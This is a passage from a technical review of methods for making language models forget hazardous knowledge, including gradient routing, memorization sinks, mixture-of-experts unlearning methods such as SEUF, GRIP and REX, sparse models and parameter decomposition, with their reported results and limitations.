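Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven model sizes, training larger models on proportionally more text. This time they kept virology and removed the other three domains. As the models grew, the compute ratio on the removed domains fell for both filtered models and GRAM, and GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size. The researchers suggest that small models mostly use specialist text to learn general language, which they can also learn elsewhere, while larger models learn more of its specialist content and so lose more when it is missing.

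Larger models also seemed more resistant to retraining, but the test was easier for them because the attack always used half a million tokens. Based on the proportions Roland and colleagues give, this was about a fifth of the smallest model's training text on each domain and about 0.2% of the largest model's. A real attacker might well collect more text for a more capable model.

The results for the two largest sizes, two billion and five billion parameters, come from a single run each, so we don't know how much they would vary. At five billion, GRAM also did better than expected on virology, which Roland and colleagues traced to mismatched settings. In the smaller runs, the way they added up gradients had diluted what the modules learned, and they had compensated by showing the modules more specialist text. For the largest run, they corrected the dilution but kept the extra text. They believe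 that with the right settings GRAM would match filtering there too, which is plausible but untested.

The experiment measured only prediction loss, so it doesn't show what any of these models could help a person do. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether the later stages of training that turn a raw model into an assistant would reinforce or erode the separation between modules. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a related method in later training to confine and remove unwanted behaviour, both in reinforcement learning on models of up to eight billion parameters and in fine-tuning on a 32-billion-parameter model.

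### A place for every document

GRAM needs a module for each domain, so it suits a short list of broad subjects. But requests to delete personal or copyrighted material can concern any one of millions of documents. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) starts with a smaller version of that problem, how to stop a model from reproducing passages repeated many times in its training text.

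The first attempt used a strict form of gradient masking, in which repeated passages updated only a reserved set of neurons and all other text updated another set. The model learned more slowly because most of its neurons could not learn anything from the repeated passages, including ordinary grammar. As training went on, deleting the reserved neurons also damaged the model's general ability more and more, even though they had learned only from the repeated passages, because the two sets had adapted to each other. Selective gradient masking and GRAM both reduce this second problem by turning the reserved parts off for some of the training.

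Ghosal and colleagues control which neurons are active instead of altering the gradients. Some neurons are shared and run on all text, while the rest form a pool of sinks. Each repeated passage activates only the same few sinks every time it appears. All the active neurons learn from the passage, but interference separates memorised passages from general knowledge. If a shared neuron starts to memorise a passage, training on later texts soon overwrites that memory, whereas a sink keeps it because it is off for most of those texts. Grammar is useful on every text, so it survives in the shared neurons.

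One study trained models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on web text with some stories repeated. An ordinary model's loss was about 200 times lower on the repeated stories than on similar new ones because it had memorised them. Switching off the sinks, the parameters meant to hold memorised text, closed more than half of that gap, though not all of it. The model still performed as well as an ordinary one on new text.

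In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, the same three researchers (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) extended the idea from repeated passages to whole sources, such as an article or a set of books. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia and treated each of about six million articles as a separate source. Each layer had 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 sinks. A random number generator, seeded with the article's title, picked the 100 sinks for that article.

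To test what the model knew, they turned sentences into questions and divided the probability of the right answer by the average probability of several plausible wrong ones. A ratio above 1 counted as knowing the fact. They then switched off an article's sinks and switched on those of the most similar other article. The model kept almost all its knowledge of facts that appeared in several articles, but lost most facts found only in that article. It could still answer questions about some of these, but so could a model retrained without the article, evidently by inference from other articles. Two ordinary unlearning methods could not separate shared facts from unique ones, and damaged knowledge of related facts as fast as they removed the target.

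A second experiment treated the seven Harry Potter books as one source among about 5,000 clusters of web pages. With the books' sinks turned off, the model's loss on the text of the books matched that of a model trained without them. Fine-tuning on part of the text restored the first model's knowledge of the rest no faster than it taught the rest to the model that had never seen the books. After an ordinary unlearning method, the knowledge returned within ten steps of fine-tuning.

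These results come from choosing a different set of sinks without changing the weights. Anyone who has the weights could work out an article's sinks from its title and switch them back on. A developer can instead set the article's sinks to zero permanently, but other articles use them too. With 100 sinks per article out of 8,000, about 75,000 articles share each sink. One deletion would remove about 1% of every other article's sinks, which might not matter, but a hundred deletions would remove about 72% of the pool. Monet has the same problem because its experts share their halves. GRAM avoids it because each module has its own weights, which a developer can leave out of a public release.

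The method is also designed to keep whatever several sources have in common. This suits a copyright claim on one article but would be wrong for virology, because a dangerous fact that appears in ten papers would survive the deletion of any one of them. A developer would have to decide before training to treat the whole field as a single source, as in the Harry Potter test. Requests that cut across the chosen sources remain an open problem. GRAM's domains also have to be fixed in advance, which is a reason to look for ways to move knowledge into removable parts after training.

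### A known location and an unknown mechanism

Gradient routing makes a network readable only in that a developer can point to the virology module and say what it is for. This requires no search for circuits, which could turn up one that the full model doesn't use. Nobody knows how the module works, however. It is an ordinary dense MLP with the usual superposition, so inspecting it would reveal no more about virology than inspecting any other part of the network. Cloud and colleagues claim only a "partially-understandable internal structure".

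Confining knowledge to a module and then deleting the module may be all a developer needs to remove it. This helps much less in showing that the removal was complete, because that depends on the remaining parameters, which are just as unreadable. The module's label shows only where the developer meant the virology to go. In the 800-million-parameter GRAM models, the core that remains after deletion also learned from half of the virology batches, by design. It probably holds little virology, because it performs like a model trained on filtered data, both before and after retraining. This is good evidence, but it is behavioural, and a researcher could have obtained it without knowing where the module was.

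Cloud and colleagues ran a more direct check on a tiny network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the last 16. They also trained a separate decoder to redraw every digit from the last 16 alone. It drew 5 to 9 well, but for 0 to 4 it produced almost the same blur each time, so it had extracted no usable information about those digits. A similar check on a language model would be to train a probe to recover virology from the activations that remain after the module is deleted, though like any probe, it could miss knowledge that is still there.

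An outside auditor also can't tell by inspecting an ordinary MLP labeled "virology" whether it learned virology or something else. To trust the label, the auditor would need to know how the developer sorted the data and which parameters each batch updated, and Thudi and colleagues found this kind of training record hard to verify. The auditor could test the module by switching it on and off, which in GRAM changes performance on virology but not on general text. This test confirms that the module holds knowledge of virology, but it can't rule out that other parameters hold it too.

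## Can an already trained model's knowledge be moved into removable experts?

Developers have to set up gradient masking before pretraining, but most already have finished models in which knowledge of virology is mixed with everything else. Many of these are mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain up to several hundred small networks, called experts, that a developer can copy, add or delete individually. REX (October 2026) gathers hazardous knowledge into new experts and then deletes them. It lowers one model's score on the biology part of WMDP from 83.2% to 32.4%. However, an ordinary unlearning step accounts for more of that drop than the deletion does, and fine-tuning on harmless text can reverse much of the drop.

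### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the usual MLP with many smaller ones, the experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. The router holds one row of weights per expert. It multiplies each row by the token's hidden state x to get a score rᵢ for each expert, and keeps the k highest scores. The layer's output is a weighted sum over the selected experts,

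y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + gₖEₖ(x),

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and its weight gᵢ is e^rᵢ divided by the sum of the same quantity over the selected experts. Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2. The first two experts run, with weights of 73% and 27%, and the other two do nothing for this token.

Real layers are much larger. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters. Each of its 40 layers selects eight of 256 experts for each token and also has a shared expert that runs on every token.

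Without correction, a router tends to send nearly all tokens to a few experts, and the others learn very little. Developers therefore usually add a load-balancing loss that pushes the router to use all the experts about equally.

### Why experts do not match subjects

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) gives two reasons to expect that a model won't keep its virology knowledge in one expert per layer, where a developer could simply delete it. First, there are too few experts for every topic to have its own, so each has to handle several. Topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering, much as concepts do in superposition. Second, load balancing works against specialisation. If a small training batch covers only a few subjects, the router still has to spread it over all the experts, which splits up each subject.

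They tested this on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. For each expert in one layer, they found the 20 sparse autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would select it, and sorted the features by meaning into about 50 groups. A single-subject expert's 20 features would all fall into one group, while 20 random features would fall into about 17. The experts' features fell into 11.3 groups on average, so they were more related than random features but far from limited to one subject.

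Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, found a clearer pattern among the neurons inside the experts. In six models, including Qwen3.5, they picked the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most to each layer's output on a given kind of text, such as medicine, mathematics or code. Two samples of the same kind shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for samples of different kinds.

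Some neurons made the list for only one subject's text. On average, 13% to 23% of experts held more than their share of a subject's exclusive neurons, and together these experts held 66% to 83% of those neurons. The same experts also served other subjects, so deleting them all would damage the model's performance on those subjects and still leave 17% to 34% of the exclusive neurons in place.

The tokens an expert receives also don't fully show what it contributes. *The Expert Strikes Back* therefore measures the text that the router sends to an expert separately from the words that the expert's output makes more likely. It has a category for domain experts, which specialise in a broad topic on both measures, so some experts may come close to the ideal. But a developer needs to find all the relevant experts, and *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts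 Language Models* (2026) reports that the data to be forgotten consistently activates several experts in both DeepSeek and Qwen models.

Developers can get experts that match subjects by training them separately. Fanì and Ersoy (2026), in *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models*, take several copies of one model, each fine-tuned on a different domain, and merge them without further training. Each copy's MLPs become the experts for its domain, and the merged model uses the average of the copies' other weights. To delete a domain, the developer drops its experts and takes its copy out of the average. If D copies have the average θ̄ and the unwanted copy has the value θ, the new average is

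(D·θ̄ − θ)/(D − 1).

For example, if a weight has the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 in four copies, its average is 5. Removing the last copy gives (20 − 8)/3 = 4, exactly the average of the other three. The router's weights come from a formula based on sums over each domain's data, so the developer can subtract the unwanted domain's sums too.

Fanì and Ersoy call this perfect unlearning. The subtraction removes everything that one copy contributed, but all the copies started from the same pretrained model. That model may have learned a good deal of biology before the biology expert was trained, and the subtraction leaves this knowledge in place.

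### Unlearning that steers around the knowledge

A developer could instead apply a standard unlearning method to the whole mixture-of-experts model. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *SEUF* that this works much worse than on dense models. On Qwen1.5-MoE, they tried gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the text it should forget less probable. The model's WMDP score fell from 41.9% to 29.5%, but its score on general questions also fell, from 59.8% to 33.9%.

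Zhuang and colleagues traced the problem to the router. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, about six to nine of the 64 experts in each layer originally handled most of the forget text. As unlearning went on, the router sent more and more of that text to other experts. The unlearning loss fell because the text no longer reached the experts that held the knowledge, so further unlearning could not change them. Instead, it damaged the experts that took over, which had little to do with the subject. The researchers call this "fake unlearning". Freezing the router's weights does not prevent it, because the router selects experts based on the hidden state, which changes whenever unlearning edits an expert in an earlier layer.

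The Selected-Expert Unlearning Framework (SEUF) finds the one expert in the whole model that gets the most weight on the text to be forgotten. It trains only that expert and its router, and adds a penalty that keeps the expert selected. With RMU as the unlearning method, SEUF raised Qwen1.5-MoE's general score after unlearning from 35.6% to 53.5%, and the WMDP score stayed near chance. But if several experts in every layer handle the text to be forgotten, editing one leaves the rest unchanged.

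In *GRIP*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested unlearned models for leftover knowledge with an attack they call expert forcing. When a forget question now went to different experts, they sent it through the experts that the original router would have selected. The attack changes no weights, so any gain in accuracy comes from knowledge that the new routing had hidden. Expert forcing raised accuracy on WMDP questions from 26% to 37% after ordinary unlearning and from 25% to 33% after SEUF.

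Their explanation is that rerouting is the easier way to lower the unlearning loss, because one small matrix controls which experts a layer uses. To measure how much the routing of retain text changed, they divided the number of experts in both the old and new selections by the number in at least one of them. Ordinary unlearning lowered this ratio from 1 to as little as 0.21, which means that only about three of the original eight experts remain in a model that selects eight per token.

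GRIP (Geometric Routing Invariance Preservation) blocks this route by restricting how the router can change. Let x be the hidden state for a piece of retain text and Δ the change to one expert's row in the router. GRIP requires

Δ·x = 0 if the router originally selected the expert for x, and

Δ·x ≤ m if it did not,

where m is the gap between that expert's score and the lowest selected score. If the lowest selected expert scores 1.0 and an unselected one scores 0.7, the second can gain up to 0.3. The same router rows also handle forget text, so fixing them on retain text limits how far the router can redirect forget text. All the experts remain free to change.

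With these limits, the routing ratio stayed at 0.94 or above. Adding GRIP to RMU raised retain accuracy from 35% to 65%, while freezing the router gave only 32%. Training took 1.7 times as long as without the limits. Expert forcing now raised the WMDP score only from 24% to 27%, which is good evidence that GRIP does not just hide knowledge behind the router. But the attack does not retrain the experts, so it could miss knowledge that unlearning had suppressed inside them. Zhu and colleagues also enforce the limits only approximately, on small batches, and do not formally guarantee that the routing stays the same.

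### Copying the experts that hazardous text uses

SEUF and GRIP edit experts that the finished model keeps. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) add new experts to a trained model, direct hazardous text to these experts, and then delete the new experts. Their method, REX (relocating into removable experts), was tested on Qwen3.5, Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B, and Intern-S2, which has the same number of layers and experts as Qwen3.5. The hazardous text came from the biology and cybersecurity collections that accompany WMDP, and the general text came from educational web pages.

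REX counts how often the router selects each expert on hazardous text and on general text, then ranks the experts by the difference. An expert selected for 30% of hazardous tokens and 28% of general tokens scores 2 points, while one selected for 12% and 1% scores 11. Without the subtraction, the method would mostly pick experts that the router selects often on all kinds of text. In each layer, REX copies the eight experts with the largest differences, along with their router rows. These copies, called target experts, increase the number of experts per layer in Qwen3.5 from 256 to 264.

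REX also scales down the originals of these eight experts, by half for biology in Qwen3.5. At full strength they would compete with their copies for hazardous text. Setting them to zero would severely damage general ability, according to Jin and colleagues, so the model also relies on even the experts most associated with hazardous text for much of its other text.

The model then trains on both kinds of text. Hazardous text updates only the target experts and the routers, while general text updates only the original experts and the routers, with the target experts switched off. This is meant to improve the original experts on general text while their hazardous knowledge fades because training no longer reinforces it. Attention and the shared experts stay frozen, so any hazardous knowledge in them remains. For biology in Qwen3.5, this stage used 164 million hazardous tokens and 109 million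 general ones.

The word "relocating" is somewhat misleading here. In four of the six combinations of model and subject, including biology in Qwen3.5, Jin and colleagues set the target experts' learning rate to zero, so those experts learn nothing new during this stage. They remain near-exact copies of the original experts, which is why they hold hazardous knowledge. Training weakens that knowledge in the originals and sends hazardous text to the copies.

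Two extra losses teach the router to do this. The first, the mass loss, concerns the average share z of the router's weight that goes to target experts. For Qwen3.5, it is

6 · max(0, 0.75 − z) on hazardous text, and

max(0, z − 0.02) on general text.

If the target experts receive 60% of the weight on hazardous text, the penalty is 6 × 0.15 = 0.9, and it disappears once they receive 75%.

A target expert could still be selected on general text with a very small weight. The second loss, the rank loss, keeps it out of the top eight altogether. If s is the eighth-highest score among the original experts and h is the highest score among the target experts, the rank loss on general text is

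30 · max(0, 0.1 − (s − h)).

If s is 1.00 and h is 0.95, the penalty is 30 × 0.05 = 1.5, even though the target expert is already just outside the top eight. The penalty falls to zero when the gap between s and h reaches 0.1.

By the end of this training, the target experts received 65% to 76% of the router's weight on hazardous biology text, up from 17% to 27% at the start. On general text they received at most about 20%. The developer then deletes the target experts and their router rows, and uses RMU to scramble what the remaining experts in three early layers do with hazardous text.

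The last stage is post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant. The developer puts the target experts back, fine-tunes the whole model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions and answers, and deletes the target experts again. The public gets this reduced version, and vetted users can have the one that still includes the target experts.

### The scores before and after fine-tuning

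Qwen3.5 originally scores 83.2% on WMDP biology questions, 58.2 points above guessing. After deletion and cleanup it scores 32.4%, a drop of 50.8 points that removes 87% of that margin. After post-training, the public version scores 42.8%, so 40.4 points of the drop, or 80%, remain.

Jin and colleagues compared REX with nine unlearning methods. Of those that left the model usable, RMU was the most effective on this test. It lowered the score to 44.1%, but the same fine-tuning raised it back to 78.3%, so only 13% of the reduction remained.

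REX was less durable on Intern-S2. The biology score fell from 83.4% to 29.6%, then rose to 55.0% after post-training. Only 53% of the drop remained, and the public model scored 30 points above guessing. RMU did far worse, with the score returning to 82.0%. On Gemma 4, REX lowered the score from 78.9% to 33.6%, and post-training raised it to 41.3%.

The cybersecurity results were more consistent. The public versions of all three models scored between 27% and 34% after post-training, although the originals scored only 51% to 59%, so there was less knowledge to remove.

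In the biology test, REX lowered Qwen3.5's MMLU score by about five points before post-training, mostly in neighbouring subjects. In the worst case for general ability, removing cybersecurity from Gemma 4 lowered its score on school mathematics problems from 71.4% to 53.6%, but post-training brought it back to 69.9%. All the training runs used the same random seed, so it isn't clear how much these results would vary with other seeds.

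To check that the choice of experts mattered, Jin and colleagues deleted eight random original experts per layer from the relocated Intern-S2 model and kept the target experts. Over five random selections, the biology score averaged 78.9%, close to the 79.4% before deletion. Deleting the target experts lowered it to 64.3%. The MMLU score was about 82% in both cases. So the target experts carry something specific to biology, and the drop is not just due to the model being smaller.

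### Separating deletion from cleanup

That 64.3% is also the best measure of what deletion alone achieves. The table gives biology scores for each part of the method. For the RMU-only column, Jin and colleagues applied REX's cleanup step, with the same settings, directly to the original model, so the scores in that column differ slightly from the RMU baseline above.

| Model | Original | Relocation and deletion only | RMU cleanup only | Both |
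|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2 | 62.9 | 41.6 | 32.4 |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 64.3 | 33.3 | 29.6 |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9 | 70.2 | 48.5 | 33.6 |

On Intern-S2, relocation and deletion account for 19.1 points of the total fall in the score, and the RMU cleanup accounts for the other 34.7. RMU alone would have brought the score to 33.3%, so without any fine-tuning, the new experts improve the final result by less than four points. On Gemma 4, deletion alone accounts for less than a fifth of the fall. After deletion, each model still answers more than 60% of the biology questions correctly, so most of the knowledge is still in the remaining parameters, and RMU then suppresses it.

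Deleting the target experts before the cleanup lowered Qwen3.5's score by 18.9 points, from 81.8% to 62.9%, while putting them back after the cleanup raised it by 48.4 points, from 32.4% to 80.8%. Jin and colleagues take the 48.4-point gain as evidence that the target experts store the knowledge. But the experts had not changed in between, so the other 29.5 points must come from how they interact with the cleanup. Most likely, hazardous text that runs through the target experts avoids much of the scrambling in the early layers, and the rest of the model can then use knowledge it had kept.

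They also tested how much each part of the relocation training contributes. On Intern-S2, gradient masking without the other two mechanisms left the biology score at 68.4% after deletion, compared with 64.3% for the full method. Gradient masking controls where new learning goes, but it doesn't directly remove knowledge already in the original experts. This is the main disadvantage of starting from a trained model. Shilov and colleagues avoided it by masking from the start of pretraining.

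### Fine-tuning the model that outsiders receive

The main comparison after fine-tuning is slightly uneven. REX fine-tunes the model with the target experts in place and then deletes them, while the rival methods apply unlearning before fine-tuning. A developer can use REX's order for its own post-training, but someone who downloads the public model can't, because it doesn't include the target experts.

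Jin and colleagues ran the other comparison as part of a study of REX's components. After deletion and cleanup, they fine-tuned the model directly on the same 250 million tokens, without putting the target experts back. The table shows the biology scores.

| Model | REX before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned with target experts, then deleted | Fine-tuned directly | RMU cleanup only, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
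| Qwen3.5 | 32.4 | 42.8 | 63.0 | 78.8 |
| Intern-S2 | 29.6 | 55.0 | 64.6 | 81.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 33.6 | 41.3 | 55.7 | 71.5 |

With direct fine-tuning, the surviving share of the fall drops from 80% to 40% in Qwen3.5, from 53% to 35% in Intern-S2, and from 83% to 51% in Gemma 4. REX still does about 16 points better than RMU alone on each model, so deletion has a lasting effect that RMU lacks. On cybersecurity, direct fine-tuning left all three models at about 36%, compared with 38% to 45% for RMU alone.

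In the first two rows, deletion alone had left Qwen3.5 at 62.9% and Intern-S2 at 64.3%. Direct fine-tuning after the RMU cleanup returned them to 63.0% and 64.6%, so it seems to have undone the cleanup in these two models but left the effect of the deletion intact. Some of the cleanup's effect survived in Gemma 4 and in the cybersecurity tests, where scores after direct fine-tuning were still lower than after deletion alone.

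This makes deletion look better in one respect, because fine-tuning on ordinary text does not bring back a missing expert. But it also means that much of the biology knowledge was still in the model after both deletion and cleanup. Jin and colleagues left the life-science material out of the fine-tuning data, and the same fine-tuning raised the original Qwen3.5's score by less than a point, so the 30-point recovery can't be mainly new learning. Deeb and Roger's relearning test relies on the same reasoning.

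It is unclear why the score rises less when the target experts are present. Jin and colleagues argue that the router sends text related to the hazardous subject to the target experts, so what the model learns from that text disappears when they are deleted. But the life-science material had been removed, so there can't have been much closely related text to send. The target experts may also compensate for the damage done by the cleanup. If the model already predicts well with them switched on, fine-tuning would do less to repair the scrambled layers. This would resemble absorption in gradient routing, but no one has tested this explanation here.

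Either way, the protection may not last after release. An outsider would start from the public, post-trained model, and Jin and colleagues do not report fine-tuning it again. Their direct test is the closest substitute for that experiment, and it suggests that the score could rise well above 42.8%.

The comparison also leaves out some of REX's strongest competitors, including SEUF and GRIP, and none of the nine rival methods it tests was designed specifically to resist later fine-tuning. More importantly, Jin and colleagues did not fine-tune any model on hazardous text, which is what someone trying to recover the knowledge would use. Running Deeb and Roger's test on independent virology facts would show how much more of the knowledge can still be recovered from the remaining experts.

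## Could readable sparse models reach frontier scale?

REX works on models with tens of billions of parameters, but nobody can read the experts it deletes. The most readable language models so far, OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, are far smaller. Their developers, Gao and colleagues, call them "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities" because they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Researchers have therefore also tried to find readable parts in dense models.

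### Why zeros are expensive

Graphics chips can't take advantage of the zeros in a sparse model. A model in which 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero should need a thousandth of the arithmetic, because a zero weight adds nothing to a sum. But most of a graphics chip's speed comes from tensor cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Gao and colleagues cite figures of about 989 trillion operations a second for an Nvidia H100's tensor cores and about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. To keep the tensor cores busy, the chip copies large blocks of neighbouring numbers out of memory. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a block of 128 by 256 weights contains about 33 nonzero weights and more than 32,000 zeros, and the chip moves and multiplies them all.

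The chip could skip the zeros if they fell in a regular pattern, but training leaves the nonzero weights wherever they help most, which is called unstructured sparsity. The OpenAI team tried two ways around this. One was to use the chip's slower general-purpose cores, which can skip zeros and were faster than the tensor cores once fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero. The other was to use tensor cores that run faster if at least two weights in every group of four are zero, but this can at most double the speed, and the team usually gained less.

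A chip built for sparse models would not close the gap either, according to Gao and colleagues. It would need wiring to carry each weight separately to the circuit that uses it, and that wiring would take up space that a dense chip devotes to arithmetic.

Training adds further costs. In a dense network, each training step involves three large multiplications of about equal size. The first computes the predictions, the second carries the error back to earlier layers, and the third works out how every weight should change. Sparse weights enter only the first two, which could in principle shrink a thousandfold. The third still has to cover the weights that are currently zero, because the procedure decides which weights survive only after it has a proposed change for all of them. Even with perfect software for the first two, a step would cost

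(0.001 + 0.001 + 1) / 3 ≈ 33%

of a step in a dense model of the same width.

The optimiser, AdamW, also stores two running averages for every weight, including the zeros. Gao and colleagues tried keeping only the most important averages, but this always made training worse. Early training steps gain little from sparsity because the number of nonzero weights falls gradually. Making the reduction within the first few steps gave a similar final loss in some experiments, which suggests that this inefficiency is avoidable.

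Many neurons also die during training, meaning they stop contributing but still use compute. The team tried to prevent this by guaranteeing each neuron at least four nonzero weights. The rule made the model's predictions worse, and they are not sure they would use it again.

Gao and colleagues think they can solve many of these problems. They left some known improvements out of their software so that they could keep changing it quickly. They consider only the hardware limit fundamental.

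### Applying the penalty to a frontier model

Training a 2025 frontier model took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to one published estimate. A sparse version that needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute would take 5 × 10²⁸ to 5 × 10²⁹ operations. If the original training run took three months, the same chips would need 25 to 250 years to train the sparse version. Each answer from the sparse model would also take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute.

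Gao and colleagues at OpenAI have the more modest goal of training a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, so a sparse equivalent would take between 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶. The upper figure is more than half the number of operations used to train the 2025 frontier model.

These figures are rough because the penalty comes from small models trained on Python. It compares sparse and dense models of equal ability, and nobody knows whether both kinds improve at the same rate with scale. If a small model's penalty of 100 rose by a quarter with every tenfold increase in compute, it would reach about 750 after nine increases. If it fell by a quarter each time, it would drop to about 7.5. Better software could also lower it.

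Sparse models might also become unreadable before the compute they need becomes impractical. The penalty measures only the extra compute needed to match a dense model's predictions, and a sparse model could match them without having circuits that anyone can follow. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond some tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still lists both this limit and the extra compute as unsolved.

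Widening a model to keep its circuits small also adds zero-valued weights. If only one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a model with ten billion nonzero weights would have ten trillion weights in total.

### Training a sparse model alongside a dense one

A developer could keep the dense model and train a sparse one to mirror it. Gao and colleagues tried this by placing a bridge before every attention layer and every MLP layer. Each bridge is a small network that translates between the two models' activations. At bridge i, an encoder fᵢ multiplies the dense model's residual stream dᵢ by a matrix and keeps only the largest results. A decoder gᵢ multiplies the sparse model's residual stream sᵢ by another matrix to map it back to the dense model's activations. The bridge amounts to a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's channels.

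The sparse model still learns to predict text in the usual way. A second loss penalises errors in translation,

NMSE(fᵢ(dᵢ), sᵢ) + NMSE(gᵢ(sᵢ), dᵢ),

where NMSE is the squared error relative to the size of the target. Two more losses test whether the models can take over from each other. In one, a text passes through the dense model as far as bridge i, crosses over, and finishes in the sparse model. The loss is the difference between the resulting prediction and the one the dense model makes by itself. The other starts in the sparse model and finishes in the dense one.

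Ideally, training would cover every mixture of dense and sparse layers. A four-layer model has eight places to choose dense or sparse, which gives 2⁸ = 256 mixtures, so the team trained only on those that switch between the two once.

The researchers tested the bridges by steering, which means changing an activation to see whether the output changes as expected. In the first experiment, a channel of the sparse model encoded whether a string had opened with a single or a double quotation mark. The researchers gave both models a double-quoted string, set the channel to its value for a single-quoted string, and used the bridge to apply the corresponding change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark.

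The second experiment used a channel that marks lines of Python that should end in a colon, such as `while True`. The researchers gave both models a line ending in `return True`, which should have no colon, and moved the channel towards its value for `while True`. The dense model became more likely to write a colon, but the effect was weaker. Gao and colleagues interpret this as only a partial edit of what the dense model represents.

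The experiments show that a readable channel in the sparse model can correspond to something the dense model uses. However, bridges translate activations, and deleting knowledge would require changing the dense model's weights. Anything a bridge fails to translate also stays in the dense model without a readable counterpart, much like the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder. Bridges don't avoid the compute penalty either, since someone still has to train a sparse model about as capable as the dense one.

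Gao and colleagues suggest saving compute by training the bridged model on one important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusal. A developer could choose virology instead. The bridged model might then help find the parts of the dense model that process virology text, but it would not include paths that work only on other kinds of text or in another language.

The team also hopes that sparse and dense models share common circuit designs, so researchers could study a GPT-3-level sparse model to learn what to look for in a frontier model. Some early evidence supports this. Sparse and dense models tend to predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random starts. But a shared design for looking up facts would not show which weights hold the facts about viruses.

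Another proposal is to build mixture-of-experts models out of weight-sparse experts. Gao and colleagues think this would save compute and might also allow more nonzero weights without mixing up the model's concepts, but they have not reported any results. Many dense models already use experts, so the saving would not by itself narrow the gap between sparse and dense models.

### Splitting dense weights into simple parts

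Parameter decomposition starts from an ordinary trained model rather than a sparse one. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed treating all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers and writing that list as a sum of simpler lists, called components. In their example, a network has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The fact may involve many neurons in several layers, but in their view it still corresponds to a single component. Setting that component to zero should affect the model only on inputs that require the fact.

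This would suit knowledge removal well, because a developer could subtract the virology components from the weights even if each was spread across the whole network.

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) splits a network's weights into components that must add up to the original weights. As few components as possible should be needed for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. A component is simpler if it acts on fewer separate directions across all the layers. During training, APD estimates which components matter most for an input, runs the network with only those, and adjusts them until the output matches that of the original network.

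APD recovered the right components in three toy networks whose workings Braun and colleagues knew in advance. But each component has as many parameters as the whole network, so storing a thousand components of an eight-billion-parameter model would take eight trillion numbers.

A successor, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD, 2025), splits each weight matrix into much smaller pieces. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, developed it into adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) and were the first to apply the approach to a whole language model. They write each weight matrix W as

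W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

Each product uvᵀ is a subcomponent. It takes the dot product of the input with v and outputs u multiplied by the result. For example, if v is (1, 0) and u is (0, 2), the input (3, 5) has a dot product of 3 with v, so the subcomponent outputs (0, 6). The last term, Δ, is whatever the subcomponents leave out. Subcomponents can outnumber the matrix's rows or columns, so they can separate concepts in superposition.

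A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is for each token, from 0 to 1. The method then tests these estimates by turning subcomponents partly or fully off. If a subcomponent has an importance of 0, the prediction should stay the same at any setting between off and fully on. SPD chooses the settings at random, while VPD also uses an adversary that searches for the most harmful combination.

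The adversary guards against the kind of false circuit that Drori found. If one subcomponent raises an answer's score by 3 and another lowers it by 3, the adversary can switch off just one, so the method must count both as important.

### What the decomposition leaves out

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, trained on a broad mixture of text. They left out the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back, so the decomposition covers about 28 million parameters. It uses roughly 10,000 subcomponents, of which an average of 205 matter for any one token.

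It also avoids a problem with sparse autoencoders, which split concepts more finely as they get larger. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The result therefore depends less on an arbitrary choice by the researcher.

The decomposition is still far from a full account of the model. The original model has a loss of 2.71. Removing Δ but keeping every subcomponent on raises the loss to 2.72, a level the original reached after 82% of its training. Keeping only the important subcomponents on raises it to between 2.94 and 3.02, a range the original reached after 8% to 12% of its training. Facts the model rarely needs have little effect on its average loss, so some could remain in Δ or in subcomponents that look unimportant.

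Bushnaq and colleagues also found a weakness when they measured how much the model's predictions changed after the adversary switched off supposedly unimportant subcomponents. On a scale where 0 means identical predictions, the difference was 0.83 after 20 rounds of search and 40.2 after 320. They don't expect complete robustness, but they think a much better result is possible. An inspector would need that better result to treat all the unimportant subcomponents as free of virology.

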